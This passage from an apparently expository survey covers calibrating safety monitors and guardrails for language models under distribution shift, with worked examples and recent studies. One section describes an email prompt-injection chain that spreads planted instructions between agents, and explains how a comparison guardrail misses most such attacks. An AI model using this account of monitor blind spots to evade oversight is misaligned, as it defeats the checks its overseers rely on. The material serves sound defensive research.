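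The researchers used half of the prompts, with 500 completions each, to train the predictor and 10% to decide when to stop training. Another 20% were for calibration and the last 20% for testing. The researchers tried average budgets from 10 to 1,200 completions per calibration prompt and aimed for 90% coverage. They compared the Optimized method with the Naive one and with an uncalibrated baseline that used the predictor's estimates with τ = 10%.

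| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Size of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | above target | lower than necessary |
| Naive | below target and erratic at small budgets | higher on average than Optimized, with the gap closing as the budget grew |
| Optimized | close to target, with little variation | rose with the budget and overtook the uncalibrated bounds |

The predictor was too pessimistic about these prompts, so calibration made the bounds longer. On the artificial data, the uncalibrated bounds failed to reach 90% coverage, so calibration shortened them. Calibration can therefore correct errors in both directions.

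The researchers set the maximum weight to 2, which limits every bound to twice the average budget. The highest possible bound was therefore 20 at the smallest budget and 2,400 at the largest, so some of the growth in the bounds follows from the design. Even at the largest budget, the method would treat all prompts with an unsafe probability below about 1 in 23,000 alike, because their true 10% bounds are above 2,400. Many prompts to a well-trained commercial model could fall into this group. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, the theorem's slack in this experiment is 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful.

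The five runs at each budget all used the same data split, so the small variation between them reflects only the randomness in selecting prompts and generating answers, not how much the result would change with a different calibration set. The split was random, like those of Bedi and colleagues, so the test involved no shift.

Davidov and colleagues name two further limitations. They treated Detoxify's labels as correct, although human labels might give different failure times. The guarantee is also marginal, so it need not hold for prompts selected because their bounds are especially low or high. For example, a developer who sends all prompts with bounds below 20 to a stronger check has no guarantee about the miss rate among the prompts that skip it.

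### Repeated answers and new prompts

The method makes two independence assumptions, only one of which is essential to the guarantee. The formula that turns p into a bound assumes that answers to the same prompt are independent and equally risky. This assumption is reasonable when the developer sends the same prompt repeatedly in separate sessions, but not for successive answers in one conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on 4,000 three-turn conversations about medical self-treatment. Every model gave unsafe guidance more often in its answer to the first follow-up than in its opening answer. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 54% had an unsafe one on the next turn.

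If answers depend on each other in this way, the formula produces poor bounds, but calibration still controls the miss rate. The proof uses only the time to each prompt's first failure, and that time can follow any pattern. A developer could in principle treat a whole conversation as one case and calibrate on the turn when it first becomes unsafe.

The method's essential assumption is that calibration and deployment prompts are independent draws from a single distribution. The researchers state that prompts can shift "even in benign real-world setups" and that this may undermine the method's validity. They propose recalibrating continually or adaptively as user behaviour changes, possibly with ideas from online conformal methods. They say they have begun to explore this, but the published experiments do not test it.

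### When riskier prompts become more common

Suppose the predictor cannot distinguish between prompts and gives each one a bound of 100. For most prompts, each answer has a 0.001 probability of being unsafe, and for a few risky prompts the probability is 0.02. A prompt is a miss if any of its first 99 answers is unsafe, which happens for 1 − 0.999⁹⁹ = 9.4% of the ordinary prompts and 1 − 0.98⁹⁹ = 86.5% of the risky ones.

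| Share of risky prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 × 9.4% + 0.005 × 86.5% = 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 9.4% + 0.10 × 86.5% = 17.1% |

With a bound of 100, the miss rate stays within the 10% budget at the first mix of prompts but greatly exceeds it at the second. It passes 10% when only about 0.74% of prompts are risky.

A more accurate predictor would make the system less sensitive to the mix of prompts. If it estimated both probabilities exactly, it would give ordinary prompts a bound of 106 and risky ones a bound of 6. The miss rate would then be just under 10% within each group, so the average would stay within the budget whatever their proportions. A predictor that identified only four in five of the risky prompts would also help. If it gave those a bound of 6 and all others kept a bound of 100, the miss rate at the second mix would be 11.0% instead of 17.1%.

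This protection depends on the predictor identifying the risky prompts that arrive later. If they concern a topic absent from its training data, it may assign them the ordinary bound, and the miss rate could again reach 17.1%. Accuracy at calibration also does not protect against concept shift. If a model update doubled the unsafe probability of every prompt, the bounds of 106 and 6 would both have miss rates of about 19%.

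### Why recalibration is expensive here

Recalibrating would restore the guarantee for the new mix of prompts, but ordinary traffic does not provide the data needed. The time to the first unsafe answer can be observed only by generating many answers to the same prompt, and a deployed model usually answers a user's prompt once. In the example with the second mix, a developer testing a bound of 100 on 1,000 new prompts would have to generate and label about 89,000 answers and would find roughly 171 misses. If every prompt were ten times safer and the bound ten times higher, the same test would need about 900,000 answers and would find about the same number of misses.

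Calibration is manageable for a small model with an automatic classifier. At the largest budget in the Llama experiment, it took less than two hours on four graphics processors. A large model would need much more computation, and human reviewers could not label that many answers. Retraining the predictor would add further computation, since its original training set required about 25 million completions.

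More efficient sampling could reduce the number of answers that must be sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would produce such answers. The paper reports estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. A developer with access to the model's activations could use such estimates to retrain the predictor. Using them for calibration would require a new proof, because the theorem of Davidov and colleagues relies on failures observed in the original model.

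## Fixed thresholds tested on new kinds of request

Three experiments from 2026 measured the effect of changing conditions on a fixed threshold, which was only estimated in the earlier examples. Researchers calibrated a threshold, then applied it unchanged after altering the wording of requests, the prompt template around each question, or the settings used to run the language model.

### A guardrail that compares texts

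An AI agent that reads email may follow instructions planted in an old message and copy them into its reply, where the next agent will read them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail designed to stop such chains. The guardrail takes three measures of how much text a draft reply shares with the ten emails the agent retrieved, and a classifier turns them into a score between 0 and 1. A high score triggers an alert.

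Xiao planted a harmless instruction to test which replies would spread it. The instruction told the agent to add seven to a ticket number, report the result and pass the procedure on. A reply counted as a real failure if the next two agents both correctly added seven to new ticket numbers. Across 72 versions of the attack, the model gpt-6-luna produced 19 real failures and gpt-6.1-sol produced none.

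Xiao calibrated the threshold on legitimate replies only. Each model wrote 192 of them, divided equally among acknowledging a message, quoting an email, paraphrasing one and reusing one as a template. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alerts. If later replies were exchangeable with these, the expected false alarm rate would be at most 4/193, or 2.1%. No calibration reply from either model triggered an alert.

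The test used another 192 legitimate replies per model, with the same four tasks in the same proportions but new request templates and differently formatted source emails.

| Model | Threshold | False alerts on new templates | Real failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | default (0.5) | 70 of 192 | 11 of 19 |
| Luna | calibrated | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 1 of 19 |
| Sol | default (0.5) | 98 of 192 | none occurred |
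| Sol | calibrated | 69 of 192 (35.9%) | none occurred |

Calibration reduced detections from 11 to 1 by raising the threshold. The new templates don't explain the drop, because both thresholds were tested on the same 19 failures. Replies that legitimately quote an email often share more text with it than replies that spread an attack, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging legitimate replies misses most attacks. In an earlier run, Xiao used the same request templates for calibration and testing. The calibrated threshold produced no false alerts on the test replies, but it missed all 13 real failures.

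The request templates and the source formats changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them broke the calibration. The effective sample is also smaller than 192, because each set of 192 replies came from only 24 templates, with eight replies each. Luna's 15 false alerts could have come from two templates. In a random split of all 48 templates, the two highest-scoring ones would both land in the test set about a quarter of the time, so Luna's result could be due to chance. Sol's 69 alerts must have come from at least nine templates, and the nine highest-scoring ones would all land in the test set in fewer than one in a thousand random splits.

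These problems did not appear in DonkeyRail's results on its original test set, where the classifier caught all 1,495 attacks at the default threshold and flagged only 1.9% of harmless replies. The new test changed both the data and the definition of an attack. The labels in the old test set matched the presence of a particular role-play phrase, which none of Luna's new replies contained. The old accuracy figures therefore measured how well the classifier recognised text with that phrase, not how well it identified replies that would influence another agent.

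### New prompt templates

A change of template can also affect a model's confidence in its answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. The model answers a question if it gives its chosen option a high enough probability, and otherwise abstains. The risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, and the budget is 10%.

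The researchers used half of the questions to choose among 100 candidate thresholds by high-probability control, allowing a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. They calibrated with a default template and tested the chosen threshold on two others, one phrased in formal academic language and one that asked the model to reason step by step. For comparison, they also recalibrated on each new template.

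| Model | Template | Error rate, old threshold (share answered) | Error rate, recalibrated (share answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | default | 7.3% (87%) | – |
| Qwen3-4B | formal | 7.8% (90%) | 7.8% (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | reasoning | 20.3% (67%) | 6.7% (36%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | default | 7.7% (73%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | formal | 9.9% (81%) | 7.4% (76%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reasoning | 4.3% (53%) | 7.5% (64%) |
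| Gemma-3-4B | default | 7.3% (52%) | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | formal | 6.2% (50%) | 7.3% (60%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | reasoning | 4.8% (35%) | 7.1% (46%) |

For Qwen, the formal template was harmless, but the reasoning template pushed the error rate to twice the permitted level. Recalibration brought the error rate back within the budget but withheld many right answers. Per 1,000 questions, right answers fell from about 537 to 336, and wrong ones from about 137 to 24. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in a different test, where the correct outcomes changed while the inputs stayed the same. After a mild change, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91% but roughly halved the share of cases the system handled. After a stronger change, the recalibrated system abstained on every case.

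The researchers attribute Qwen's failure to the reasoning template, which they say lowered the model's confidence so that the old threshold let through uncertain answers. Lower confidence explains why Qwen answered fewer questions, but it does not alone explain why a larger share of those answers were wrong. One possible explanation is that many answers moved closer to the threshold. For example, if 80% of the accepted answers are very confident and wrong 3% of the time, while the other 20% are borderline and wrong 22% of the time, the overall error rate is 6.8%. If a new template lowers the model's confidence in most answers, some borderline answers will fall below the threshold, and many formerly confident ones will become borderline. If borderline answers then make up 80% of those accepted, the error rate rises to 18.2%.

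Another possible explanation is that the same stated confidence became less reliable. The paper does not report Qwen's overall accuracy under each template, or its error rate at each level of confidence, so readers cannot tell the two explanations apart.

With the reasoning template, the old threshold became too cautious for Llama and Gemma. Both models made fewer errors than the budget allowed and abstained on questions that a recalibrated threshold would have let them answer. The researchers suggest that reasoning made these models more accurate by moving probability towards the right option. That fits the lower error rates, but such a shift would normally lead a model to answer more questions at a fixed threshold, and both models answered fewer.

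The calibration rule also fell short when the template stayed the same. In repeated random splits, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although the rule is meant to allow this in only 5%. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration sets. Searching over 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried may also contribute, as may chance variation in the test halves. These effects are much too small to explain an error rate of 20.3%.

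### The same questions at different settings

Developers often *quantize* a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory. In the same paper, the researchers quantized the three models to 8 or 4 bits and recalibrated at each precision. The error rate stayed below 10%, but because they recalibrated, this does not show that a threshold set before quantization would still keep it there. After recalibration, Gemma answered only 6% of questions at 4 bits, compared with 29% at full precision.

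In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested what happens without recalibration. They ran eight small language models on four datasets at 12 combinations of three precision levels and four *temperatures*. A lower temperature concentrates more of a model's probability on its most likely outputs. The models, prompts and distribution of questions stayed the same throughout.

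The audit used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of candidate answers instead of one. The set includes every answer that the model gives a probability above a calibrated cutoff. The target is for 90% of sets to contain the correct answer, which is equivalent to a 10% risk budget where each set without the correct answer counts as a miss.

The clearest failure was on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with up to ten options. When the eight models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, cutoffs calibrated at that setting gave sets that contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time on average. Cutoffs from the other 11 settings averaged 63.9%, and the worst cutoff for each model averaged 50.8%. An operator who calibrated at the wrong setting could therefore miss the correct answer nearly 50% of the time instead of 10%, even with the same mix of questions.

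The sets also became smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 6.2 options with the matching cutoff and 3.5 with the others. Without labels, this would look like an improvement, because the model would seem to have narrowed down the answer.

For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. A cutoff of 15% keeps the third option at a temperature of 1 but drops it at 0.5. If that option is correct, lowering the temperature causes a miss. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top choice and its accuracy don't change. Temperature works exactly this way in the audit when each answer is a single token, but with longer answers the order can change too.

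Lower temperatures do not always cause more misses. When Qwen2.5-7B sorted DBpedia texts into 14 categories at a temperature of 0.5, with cutoffs from other settings, its sets contained the correct category 94.6% of the time, which was better than its target. The paper's averages imply about 44% at the three higher temperatures. This is probably because the model's first choice is usually correct on this easy task. A lower temperature raises the probability of the first choice and helps it pass the cutoff, while a higher temperature can push it below. On difficult questions, the correct answer is more often further down the list, where a lower temperature reduces its probability.

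Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantization and temperature can each cause failures when the other is held fixed. Their averages do not establish this for quantization, because they combine the two effects. To isolate quantization, the researchers fixed the temperature at which the models were deployed, but they still included cutoffs calibrated at every temperature. For any one deployment setting, nine of the 11 mismatched cutoffs came from a different temperature. The paper also charts every pair of settings, which would allow a cleaner comparison.

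An operator who does not know which setting will be used can calibrate at each one and apply the most cautious cutoff. This restored the 90% target in nearly every case but enlarged the sets. On MMLU-Pro at 4 bits, averaged over the four temperatures, Qwen2.5-7B's sets grew from 6.2 options to 8.6. Questions have at most ten options, so sets that large rule out very little.

### Harmless changes and the direction of failure

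Some thresholds transfer well. Bedi and colleagues transferred their thresholds for flagging omissions in medical summaries between five datasets. In 19 of 20 transfers, the risk stayed within the 15% limit, and in the other it reached 15.5%. The risk had started well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the change. However, the thresholds were no longer efficient, because the researchers had chosen them for a different balance between risk and the amount of text to review.

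How well a threshold transfers can depend as much on the direction of the transfer as on the pair of datasets. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) moved safety thresholds with a 5% false alarm target between two collections of images and text. The false alarm rate stayed below about 22% in one direction but reached 79% in the other. The prompt-template study found a similar asymmetry between easy and hard questions. With a threshold calibrated on hard questions, the models abstained on nearly all the easy ones, although with a recalibrated threshold they could answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. When another model's confidence was used to judge difficulty, Qwen had an error rate of 23.3% on hard questions with a threshold calibrated on easy ones.

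A model can be accurate before the change and still fail after it. In the template experiment, Qwen was the most accurate of the three models under the default template, answering 87% of all questions correctly, compared with 82% for Llama and 78% for Gemma. Yet only Qwen exceeded the budget under the reasoning template.

Measures of how well a score ranks cases can mislead in the same way, because whether a threshold works depends on the scores' values as well as their order. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studied models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the models were still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones, but even in the best pairing of model and guardrail, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

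Changes in the scores can show an operator without labels that something is different, but not whether the risk has risen. Under the reasoning template, the share of questions answered at the old threshold fell by 17 to 20 percentage points for all three models, but the error rate nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by at least a third for the other two.

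## Correcting in advance for an expected change in queries

An operator who expects users' queries to change can allow for the change when choosing the threshold. If the operator can estimate the new mix of queries, they can reweight the calibration cases to estimate the risk under that mix. Otherwise, they can assume a limit on how far the mix will shift and choose a threshold that keeps the risk within budget for every mix inside that limit.

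### Reweighting the calibration cases

Let p(x) be the frequency of query x in the calibration data, q(x) its frequency in deployment, and r(x) its risk. Under covariate shift r(x) stays the same, so

deployment risk = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r(x).

The second step only multiplies and divides by p(x). The result is an average over calibration queries that weights each loss by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). This ratio exists only if every query that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in calibration.

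In the first section's example, a monitor missed 19 of 950 unsafe cases of a common kind and 10 of 50 of a rare kind. The rare kind then grew from 5% to 30% of unsafe cases, so each common case gets a weight of 0.70/0.95 = 0.737 and each rare case a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6. The weighted miss rate is (19 × 0.737 + 10 × 6)/1,000 = 7.4%, which is the true risk under the new mix.

The version of conformal risk control that Angelopoulos and colleagues proved for covariate shift also gives the next case its own weight and assumes the worst loss for it:

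(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w of next case) / (Σ wᵢ + w of next case) ≤ α

If the next case is rare, the left-hand side is (74 + 6)/(1,000 + 6), or 8.0%. This exceeds a 3% budget, so the operator has to replace the old threshold with a stricter one. With exact weights, the guarantee is as strong as it was without a shift.

If the chance that a given query is unsafe has not changed, the operator can estimate the weights without knowing which of the new queries are unsafe. A query's density ratio among unsafe cases is then its ratio among all queries times a constant, and the constant cancels in the rule. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell calibration queries from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a query an 80% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

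### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on a few cases. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000²/(950 × 0.737² + 50 × 6²), or about 432. The 1,000 weighted cases provide about as much information as 432 equally weighted ones.

Small shifts, such as the weekend rise in personal use that Anthropic measured, reduce the effective sample much less. An operator who wants to limit false alarms at weekends could reweight 1,000 harmless weekday cases to raise the share of personal use from 35% to 50%, and still have an effective sample of about 910. This assumes that personal conversations are as likely to set off false alarms at weekends as on weekdays.

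If the calibration set contains only five cases of a kind that grows to 30% of queries, each of the five has a weight of 60, and the effective sample size falls much further, to 54. When another case of that kind arrives, the corrected risk is at least 60/1,060, or 5.7%, even if the monitor missed nothing in calibration. No threshold can then meet a 5% budget except one that flags everything.

### Choosing a system prompt for hostile queries

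An early application to language models was choosing the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each user's query. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) calculates a high-probability upper bound on the risk of each candidate prompt and keeps the candidates whose bound is within the risk budget. The developer can then use the most helpful of these.

In one test, Zollo and colleagues required at least 92.5% of a chatbot's replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with 95% confidence. They compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries from an Anthropic dataset. The prompt with the best helpfulness score did not meet this requirement on new queries. When asked about sabotaging a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb with that prompt but refused with the one selected by the method.

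That test involved no shift. For a developer who has scored replies to ordinary queries but only unscored examples of the queries to come, the researchers extended the method as follows:

1. A classifier estimates each calibration case's density ratio, with an interval that contains the true ratio for every query with probability at least 1 − δ_w.
2. The method keeps each case at random with probability w/b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight. In the two-kind example, b is 6, so it keeps all 50 rare cases and about 117 of the 950 common ones. These have the new 70/30 mix.
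3. It calculates the usual bound on the cases it kept, with failure probability δ.
4. It loosens the bound to allow for errors in the weights. The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

Random selection produces an unweighted sample, so bounds designed for ordinary data still work. But it discards information, leaving about 167 cases in the example, compared with an effective sample size of 432 for the weighted set.

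Zollo and colleagues tested the extension on a change from ordinary queries to queries from Anthropic's red-teaming data, using 40,000 scored ordinary cases and 38,961 unscored red-teaming cases. They aimed to bound the median toxicity of replies under one system prompt, with 90% confidence overall.

The bound from ordinary queries was 0.00078, which failed because the median on held-out red-team queries was 0.00083. It was too low by only 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times that median. The median is also a weak measure of safety, because almost half of the replies could be highly toxic without affecting it. The experiment shows that the correction can work with estimated weights, but not that it would protect against the worst replies.

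The developer also needs a sample of the future queries. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample directly from a true adversarial distribution, so they use red-team queries instead. The bound applies to real attackers' queries only to the extent that they resemble the red team's.

### Weights from prompt embeddings

Density ratios are hard to estimate for text because almost every prompt is unique. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. A classifier then estimates the ratios from the embeddings. The method uses these ratios to calibrate a cutoff for sets of candidate answers, like the sets in Doula and Mühlhäuser's audit.

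A new prompt that differs greatly from the calibration data can have such a large weight that the prediction set has to include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which lets them use one cutoff for the whole batch of new prompts.

This replacement gives up the exact guarantee. For a 90% target, the theorem guarantees that the sets contain the correct answer with probability at least 90% minus a penalty. The penalty is a weighted average of total variation distances, each measured between the original data and the data after one calibration score is swapped with the new prompt's score. The theorem holds for any weights calculated without the new labels, but poor weights can increase the penalty, and even exact weights do not generally reduce it to zero. The operator cannot calculate the penalty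 without knowing how the new scores are distributed.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell at least slightly below it on more than half of all pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage for every model and reduced the number of large shortfalls, but it also produced somewhat larger sets.

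Coverage improved most where it had been lowest, and Lin and colleagues argue from this that the method adapts to the shift. But making all sets larger would produce a similar pattern, since coverage that is already high has little room to rise. To distinguish between the two explanations, the method could be compared with ordinary calibration at a stricter target, chosen so that the average set size is the same. The paper's main baseline instead uses ordinary calibration at the same 90% target as the method.

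A better classifier would not necessarily give better weights. Questions about different subjects overlap little, so a classifier that separated them perfectly would give every calibration question a weight near zero. The next section describes a collapse of estimated weights in safety classifiers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls density-ratio estimation ill-posed in high dimensions and notes that estimation errors void guarantees that depend on exact ratios. Its method avoids this estimation by directly limiting how much a model's new behaviour may differ from its calibrated behaviour, but a developer cannot impose such a limit on users.

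### Updating the weights as queries arrive

A single set of weights can become outdated if the mix of queries keeps changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights after each new prompt while keeping the same labelled calibration set. It splits an answer into claims, scores how likely each one is to be true and deletes those that score below a threshold. An answer counts as an error if any false claim remains.

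CoFact estimates the density ratios with several models that learn from different stretches of recent traffic. The models last for 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and CoFact gives more influence to those that have performed well. It can therefore respond to both sudden and gradual changes without labels for the new answers. The later section on updating the threshold after every answer covers methods that use weights to follow drift in a labelled stream.

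The theorem limits the difference between the average error rate over T rounds and the target α. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

max{(V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T} + 1/√n,

where n is the number of calibration cases and V is the total amount by which the distribution changes from round to round. If the changes eventually stop, the limit shrinks as T and n grow. If the distribution keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the first term does not shrink. The theorem also covers only the average over all rounds, so a period of high risk can be offset by a period of low risk.

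Unlike the theorem of Lin and colleagues, this one requires the logarithm of the density ratios to be a linear function of the features that the system extracts from each case. The ratios must also stay below a fixed maximum, and the estimated weights must not shrink towards zero across the calibration data. The same prompt and answer must always have the same probability of containing false claims.

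Hu and colleagues compared CoFact with a fixed threshold and with the method in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). That method protects against every reweighting in a family that the operator specifies in advance, such as all mixes of certain topics. If the family allows any mix of the common and rare kinds in the earlier example, the threshold has to meet the budget for each kind separately.

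The comparison used medical answers from MedLFQA and short biographies from WikiData, with four patterns of simulated change over 2,000 rounds. The target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims.

| Dataset | Method | Answers without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA | fixed threshold | 81–83% | 91% |
| MedLFQA | Cherian and colleagues | 94–95% | 36–40% |
| MedLFQA | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
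| WikiData | fixed threshold | 88% | 78% |
| WikiData | Cherian and colleagues | 72–73% | 91% |
| WikiData | CoFact | about 90% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. The simulated changes suited it because the researchers made them by drawing cases from one labelled pool in changing proportions, which left the risk of each case unchanged.

They also calibrated on the earlier half of a set of real prompts from WildChat and tested on the later half. The fixed threshold stayed below the target. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 rounds and came close to 90% only after about 150 of roughly 350 rounds. An operator would therefore have had weaker protection just after the switch to new traffic, when there was little data for estimating the weights.

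### Bounding the risk within a distance

An operator who cannot estimate the new mix can instead bound the risk for every distribution within a certain distance of the calibration data. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, do this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance:

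H = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x)))

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. In the two-kind example, the sum is √(0.95 × 0.70) + √(0.05 × 0.30) = 0.938, so H is about 0.25.

For a loss between 0 and 1 with mean R and variance V on the calibration distribution, C-RAG's bound on the risk at any distance up to ρ is

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √V,

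plus allowances for sampling error. For small ρ, the last term dominates and grows almost linearly. With the example's starting risk of 2.9%, the bound without sampling error is 9.5% at a distance of 0.1 and 19.5% at 0.2.

At the example's actual distance of 0.25, the bound is about 25%, although the true risk is 7.4%. The bound is this high because it has to cover every shift of that size, including one that makes only the missed cases more common, which could raise the risk to 25%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% chance of failure, the allowances for sampling error raise the bound above 40%.

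Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7B on four text-generation datasets. The loss measured how much the output differed from a reference text, so they tested quality rather than safety. They created shifts by reweighting the test cases, so they could calculate each distance exactly. The measured risks stayed below the bound, which grew roughly linearly with distance and remained informative up to 0.2. In the two-kind example, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to the rare kind growing from 5% to about 24% of unsafe cases.

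### Penalties for cases that no longer fit

Weights can also reduce a bound on lost coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the coverage of a calibrated prediction set falls below its target by at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance is between the distribution of the original data and the distribution after one calibration case is swapped with the new case. Calibration cases that differ greatly from current ones should therefore have low weights. The weights do not have to be density ratios, and the operator can set them by the age of each case or by another rule chosen in advance.

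Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the result to any bounded loss that never increases with more caution. With weights between 0 and 1 that add up to N, the operator chooses a threshold for which

N/(N+1) × (weighted average loss) + 1/(N+1) ≤ α.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is then at most α plus the weighted average distance.

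For example, suppose cases are independent and their distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001 with each new case. If 1,000 past cases have equal weights, the penalty can reach 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, the penalty is at most about 2 points. But with these weights, N can never exceed 99, however many labels the operator collects, so the only threshold that meets a budget below 1% is one that flags everything.

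In a simulated stream with a 20% budget, the average loss under gradual drift was 22.5% with equal weights and 18.2% with these declining weights. With two abrupt changes, the losses were 24.6% and 19.6%, respectively. However, the calibration set kept gaining fresh labels throughout the stream, and old labels alone would not have produced the same improvement.

For question answering, Farinhas and colleagues also tried giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new one. The risk was 30% with or without the weights, as intended, while the average number of candidate answers fell from 24.6 to 23.0. This is a gain in efficiency, but the test used random splits of one dataset, so it did not measure whether the weights protect against shift.

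### Unseen queries, changed risks and unknown distances

Reweighting cannot supply evidence about kinds of queries that never occurred in calibration. Suppose all 1,000 unsafe calibration cases are of one common kind, with a 2% miss rate. A new kind with a 20% miss rate then makes up 30% of unsafe traffic. The old cases all have the same weight, so the weighted miss rate is still 2%, while the true rate is 7.4%. The effective sample size is still 1,000, so it does not reveal the problem. The average weight can reveal it if the operator has not rescaled the weights. Exact density ratios average 1 when calibration covers all the new traffic, but here they average 0.70 because 30% of that traffic is of a kind absent from calibration.

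Under concept shift, reweighting can fail even when the weights are right, because the losses are out of date. In the original example, if a model update doubles the miss rate on every kind of query, reweighting for the new mix still gives an estimate of 7.4%, but the true rate is 14.8%.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a change of model by calibrating a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Weights based only on prompts cannot correct for this change. CoFact's weights also depend on the answer, so they could in principle correct for some of it, but only if identical answers are equally likely to be false whichever model writes them.

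A distance bound can cover both new kinds of query and changed risks, provided the distance includes changes in labels or losses as well as in queries. But the operator has to choose the maximum distance before the new traffic arrives. Kang and colleagues knew this maximum because they had created the shifts themselves.

Past traffic is of limited use here. If a classifier can tell last month's queries from this month's with 65% accuracy, given equal numbers of queries from each, the total variation distance between the months is at least 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. This is a lower limit for past months, but the guarantee requires an upper limit for future ones. Much of the distance may also be unrelated to safety. For example, mentions of recent news could make two months easy to tell apart even if the monitor worked equally well in both.

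An operator can calculate how large a shift a threshold can tolerate instead of guessing the distance. If the true miss rate is 1% and the limit is 3%, the total variation bound guarantees that the miss rate stays within the limit up to a distance of 0.02. That covers any shift affecting up to 2% of unsafe cases, far less than the growth of the rare kind from 5% to 30%.

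## Watching safety classifiers for shift without labels

An operator who cannot predict how queries will change can keep the existing threshold and watch for signs that new queries differ from the calibration set. Labeling new queries is slow and expensive, but the classifier already scores every query, so monitoring the scores takes almost no extra work.

Leong (2026) tested this idea on four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The study is a single-author preprint, and its corrected version from October 2026 lists 19 changes to the previous one, including fixes to two errors in the detection code. Leong reran the main experiment after these fixes, and the overall detection rate rose only slightly, from 86.6% to 86.8%.

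### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

Leong's classifiers give each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the prompt is more likely to be unsafe. The detector works as follows:

1. It stores the first w scores as a reference, which stays frozen from then on. Leong used w = 100 and w = 200.
2. It keeps a sliding window of the latest w scores, so each new score replaces the oldest one.
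3. After every prompt, it calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the window and the reference.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a preset level.

The KS distance is the largest gap, at any score s, between the share of reference scores at or below s and the share of window scores at or below s. For example, suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.40, and the window scores are 0.02, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. All five reference scores are at or below 0.40, but only two of the five window scores are, which gives a gap of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. No other score gives a larger gap, so the KS distance is 0.6.

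With a window of 100, one new score can change the distance by at most 0.01. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm level for the DeBERTa classifier was 0.292. If the window started out identical to the reference, it would take at least 30 new scores to set off the alarm. In practice it can take fewer, because two samples of the same traffic differ a little by chance.

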